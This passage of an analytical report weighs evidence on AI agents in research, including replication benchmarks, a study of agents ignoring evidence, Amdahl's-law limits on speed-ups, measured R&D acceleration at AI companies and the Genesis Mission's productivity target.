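Agents scored much lower on a stricter test, *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). It divides 19 astrophysics papers into 107 tasks, written with the papers' authors. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 19.3%. The other models tested were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. All were released in 2025 and are well behind the models of 2026.

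The benchmark's rules were also stricter. Ye and colleagues removed the key results from the papers and barred agents from using the original code. An agent earned credit for a task only if every number fell within a margin that the papers' authors had set. Each attempt could use at most six hours and 5 million tokens, though most agents stopped sooner, either claiming success or giving up. Stevens's agents could see the answers, use any code they found and ask for help, and they used about 200 million tokens per paper, 40 times the benchmark's limit. Some of the gap between 19% and his scores must come from better models, but nobody can tell how much without running the new models under the old rules.

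In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents reach their answers, running them more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a simulation of molecules. Others required the agent to infer the answer from evidence it gathered. In one, it had to identify the metals dissolved in a liquid by adding chemicals to a limited sample and observing the results.

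The agents did well when the procedure was known and the instructions were detailed. On the hardest versions of two detective tasks, even the best scored below 60%, and the chance of succeeding four times in a row was under 10%. Their written reasoning helps explain why. In 68% of the records, an agent collected evidence but did not use it. An agent revised its hypothesis after a result contradicted it in only 26% of the records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled these records, and its labels matched human experts' labels about 96% of the time in a sample of 25.

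Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a correct answer reached this way deserves little trust, because nobody knows whether the same approach will work on the next problem. Reproducing a paper mostly means following a known procedure, which the agents did best, so high replication scores in Stevens's experiment are weak evidence of how they would handle an open question.

The study tested GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and GPT-OSS-120B (2025), so its percentages probably do not describe the agents of December 2026. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, it is not yet known how agents built on reasoning models would do on the same tasks.

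The mathematical results of autumn 2026 also limit the argument's scope. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, it does not matter whether the model ignored evidence or guessed wildly while producing it. The drift-diffusion program that worried Stevens in 2024 has no equivalent check. A computer can confirm that the code solves the equations correctly, but someone has to compare the answer with measurements to tell whether they are the right equations for a real semiconductor.

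## How much faster research would become

Stevens's agents already do parts of a computational scientist's job in a fraction of the usual time. His forecasts for research as a whole range from a doubling of productivity to a century of progress in ten years. The figures are hard to compare because some apply to one tool or project and others to all of science.

### From tenfold discovery to "cognitive labor"

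In his 2023 testimony, Stevens said that AI would speed up discovery "by 10 times or more" in some cases, and that sufficiently powerful AI might allow a century of progress in ten years. A few successful projects would be enough to confirm the first claim. The second requires a tenfold gain across science as a whole. The largest gains he could point to at the time were in single steps of research, where AI had sped up some calculations in weather prediction and molecular chemistry by a factor of 100 or more.

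By July 2025 Stevens was imagining individual scientists with 1,000 AI agents, or with an assistant about 100 times faster than a person. He estimated that each assistant would need two to four GPUs, so providing one for each of DOE's 40,000 scientists and engineers would take 80,000 to 160,000 GPUs. The lower figure is achievable, since *Decoding the Genesis Mission* (2026), an announcement of one of his talks, gives 100,000 GPUs for DOE's new Solstice and Equinox systems. But scientists will also want those machines for simulations and training models.

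Stevens compared the change to the Industrial Revolution. Steam engines turned heat into mechanical work, and he said data centres turn electrical power into "cognitive labor". A modern AI chip draws roughly a kilowatt, so his assistant would use about as much power as one or two electric kettles. If he is right, a country could increase its research by building power stations and data centres as well as by training people. But cognitive labour has no standard unit like those for mechanical work, and counting tokens doesn't measure it, because a million tokens may contain a proof or a long series of wrong guesses.

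His Argonne colleague Ian Foster told the same 2025 conference that science would probably need more money for computing and fewer people, who would take on harder problems, according to BigDATAwire. He pointed out that computers had become faster by orders of magnitude over 30 years while the number of scientists had barely grown. That only partly supports his forecast, because it suggests that faster tools can leave the workforce about the same size. Cutting the workforce could also do harm later. Duraisamy, who took notes at a Genesis Mission meeting in February 2026, described a worry that scientists learn to judge results by doing the routine work themselves, so if AI does that work, fewer people may be able to tell when it is wrong.

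### Amdahl's law

Stevens has raised the main objection to his own larger numbers. In the abstract of his 2025 talk on "artificial super-intelligence", Stevens wrote that great speed-ups in forming hypotheses, running simulations and interpreting data would "collide with bottlenecks in chemistry, fabrication, and field observation". He compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule that programmers use to work out how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it:

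S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a study takes a year, and an assistant does 80% of the work 100 times faster than a person would. That part now takes 0.008 of a year. The other 20% still takes 0.2 of a year, so the whole study takes 0.208 of a year, or about 11 weeks, which is 4.8 times faster than before. Even an assistant that worked instantly would make the study only five times faster.

A tenfold gain requires p to be about 0.91, which leaves about 33 days of the original year for everything the assistant cannot speed up, such as growing crystals, waiting for an instrument or responding to referees. A fivefold gain requires a p of about 0.81, and a doubling about 0.51. Stevens's 100-times assistant from 2025 is therefore compatible with the gains of two, five or ten times that he discussed in 2026. A field's gain depends mostly on how much of its work the assistant can do.

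The law also shows where money would help most. In the same example, making the assistant ten times faster again would raise the overall gain from 4.8 to just under 5. Using robots to do the remaining work twice as fast would instead raise it to 9.3. These numbers support the call in Stevens's abstract for "a strategic rebalancing of the entire research pipeline".

By his count, three in four DOE scientists are experimentalists. Suppose AI made the computational quarter 100 times faster and did nothing for the rest. If all the scientists worked on separate studies and had previously finished them at the same rate, the total number of studies would rise almost 26-fold, but all the extra ones would be computational. If each discovery instead required one quarter computational work and three quarters experimental work, discoveries would come only 1.3 times as fast. Most research lies between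 these extremes, and experimentalists also spend time on planning, analysis and writing that AI can speed up. Even so, AI could increase the number of papers far more than the number of discoveries.

Amdahl's law assumes that the work itself stays the same, but scientists may change it. As calculation gets faster, they can simulate more candidates and test fewer, as Stevens proposed in 2019. That would reduce the time spent on slow tests as well as on calculation. How far this can go depends on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A century of progress in ten years is easier to imagine in mathematics, where p can be close to 1, than in medicine, where a trial may have to follow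 patients for years.

### What the token budget would pay for

In his 2026 talk, Stevens mentioned twofold and fivefold productivity gains just before estimating 100 trillion tokens a year for DOE's staff, and a tenfold gain shortly afterwards. He did not say which of these gains the tokens would produce.

His replication experiment allows a rough check. The agents used about 200 million tokens per paper. He guessed that original work takes 10 to 30 times as much effort, so a new study would need 2 to 6 billion tokens. The budget's 2.5 billion tokens per person would cover roughly 0.4 to 1.25 such studies a year.

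DOE's scientists publish few papers per head. Stevens counted about 250,000 papers from ten laboratories since 2000, or a little under 10,000 a year. His budget would cover about 17,000 to 50,000 new studies a year, which is 1.7 to 5 times as many. The estimate is closer to a two- to fivefold gain than to a tenfold one. The comparison is approximate, because it leaves out the laboratories' unpublished work and they probably publish more now than their average since 2000. It also applies only to studies that agents can complete on a computer, because the budget covers tokens but not samples, technicians or time at an X-ray source.

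The budget is also far too small to keep 1,000 agents running for each scientist. For his next experiment, Stevens expected 200 to 300 agents to use more than 100 billion tokens in ten days, or at least 33 million tokens per agent per day. At that rate, one person's annual budget would run one agent for at most 75 days. Running 1,000 agents all year would take nearly 5,000 times that budget.

In that experiment, Stevens wanted to reproduce 1,000 papers in ten days. He thought the agents could succeed with 70% to 85% of them and expected the work to involve about 350 terabytes of data. His figure of 100 billion tokens was probably too low, since 1,000 papers would take 200 billion at the rate of his earlier experiment. He hoped to learn what the Genesis Mission's platform must provide for agents and how much more effort original work takes than replication. No public report of the run seems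 to have appeared by early December 2026. Without one, the factor of 10 to 30 remains a guess, and so does any number of studies calculated from it.

Schwartz and colleagues have since run their economics workflow on more than four times as many publications as Stevens planned to cover, but each of theirs came with the authors' own code and data, which makes the task much easier. They report that in 496 articles the workflow also made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Such a speedup would barely shorten a project in which computing takes a day and the rest of the work takes a year.

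### Measured gains

AI companies are a good place to look for early gains, because their researchers work mainly on computers and can often score results automatically. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

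The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. An outsider would need that analysis to apply Amdahl's law.

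By contrast, Google DeepMind found in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the company's internal index of model capability, which had risen at a steady rate.

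Outside the AI companies, the best measurements concern programming. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives evidence that newer models speed up software developers, unlike those of early 2025, although METR's method of testing this had become unreliable. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, that gap would arise if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Downloads did not keep pace with releases, so the extra releases may overstate how much users gained.

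DOE laboratories maintain more than 10 billion lines of code, by Stevens's count. But writing a program is one step towards a scientific result, just as writing code is one step towards a software release. These studies make it believable that research output could double in work done entirely on computers, but none shows anything close to a tenfold gain for a whole organisation.

### The Genesis Mission's target

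The Genesis Mission aims to double research productivity within a decade, which is much less than Stevens's largest claims. Darío Gil repeated that goal at an Amazon event in June, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). If productivity rose steadily and doubled by the tenth year, the decade would produce as much progress as about 14 years at the old pace. Stevens's claim of a century of progress in ten years is about seven times that amount.

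Even a doubling is ambitious for a programme of this size. According to Duraisamy's notes, American research spending is $1 trillion, and industry pays 80% of it. IFP, a science policy think tank, counted $320 million in awards for the mission's platform and a call for proposals worth another $294 million. Together they equal about 0.06% of that spending. Stevens told the Senate that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be necessary, and that project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office to support the mission. When IFP wrote in 2026, the House had signalled that it would not provide the extra money and the Senate was still deliberating. Partner companies may add computing power and tokens, but public funding so far is well below the scale Stevens said was necessary.

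The mission's first year has mostly produced agreements, awards and new teams. The first teams to work on its challenges receive $500,000 to $750,000 each for nine months, according to R&D World, and can then apply for a second phase. It is too early to expect them to change national productivity, and a change would be hard to detect because the Department of Energy's website for the mission gives no measure of productivity and no starting figure.

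IFP's main criticism is that the mission has too many goals. It has 26 challenges, from fusion energy to digitising old nuclear records, and is also building a general platform for science. IFP pointed out that the Manhattan Project had only one goal. DOE's call for proposals added to the confusion by listing 21 priority areas that only partly match the 26 challenges.

Some participants at the February meeting worried more about what would happen if the mission succeeded. Duraisamy wrote that if DOE measured productivity by volume, doubling it would slow real discovery "by burying it in noise". Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, had already roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, according to arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow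 scope", and on 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

AI agents could also help journals handle the flood of papers by checking submissions, as Stevens suggested. But counting correct papers would still reward ones that don't matter. IFP wants DOE to choose fewer goals and define their outcomes in numbers. One of the 26 challenges already comes close, aiming to develop nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.
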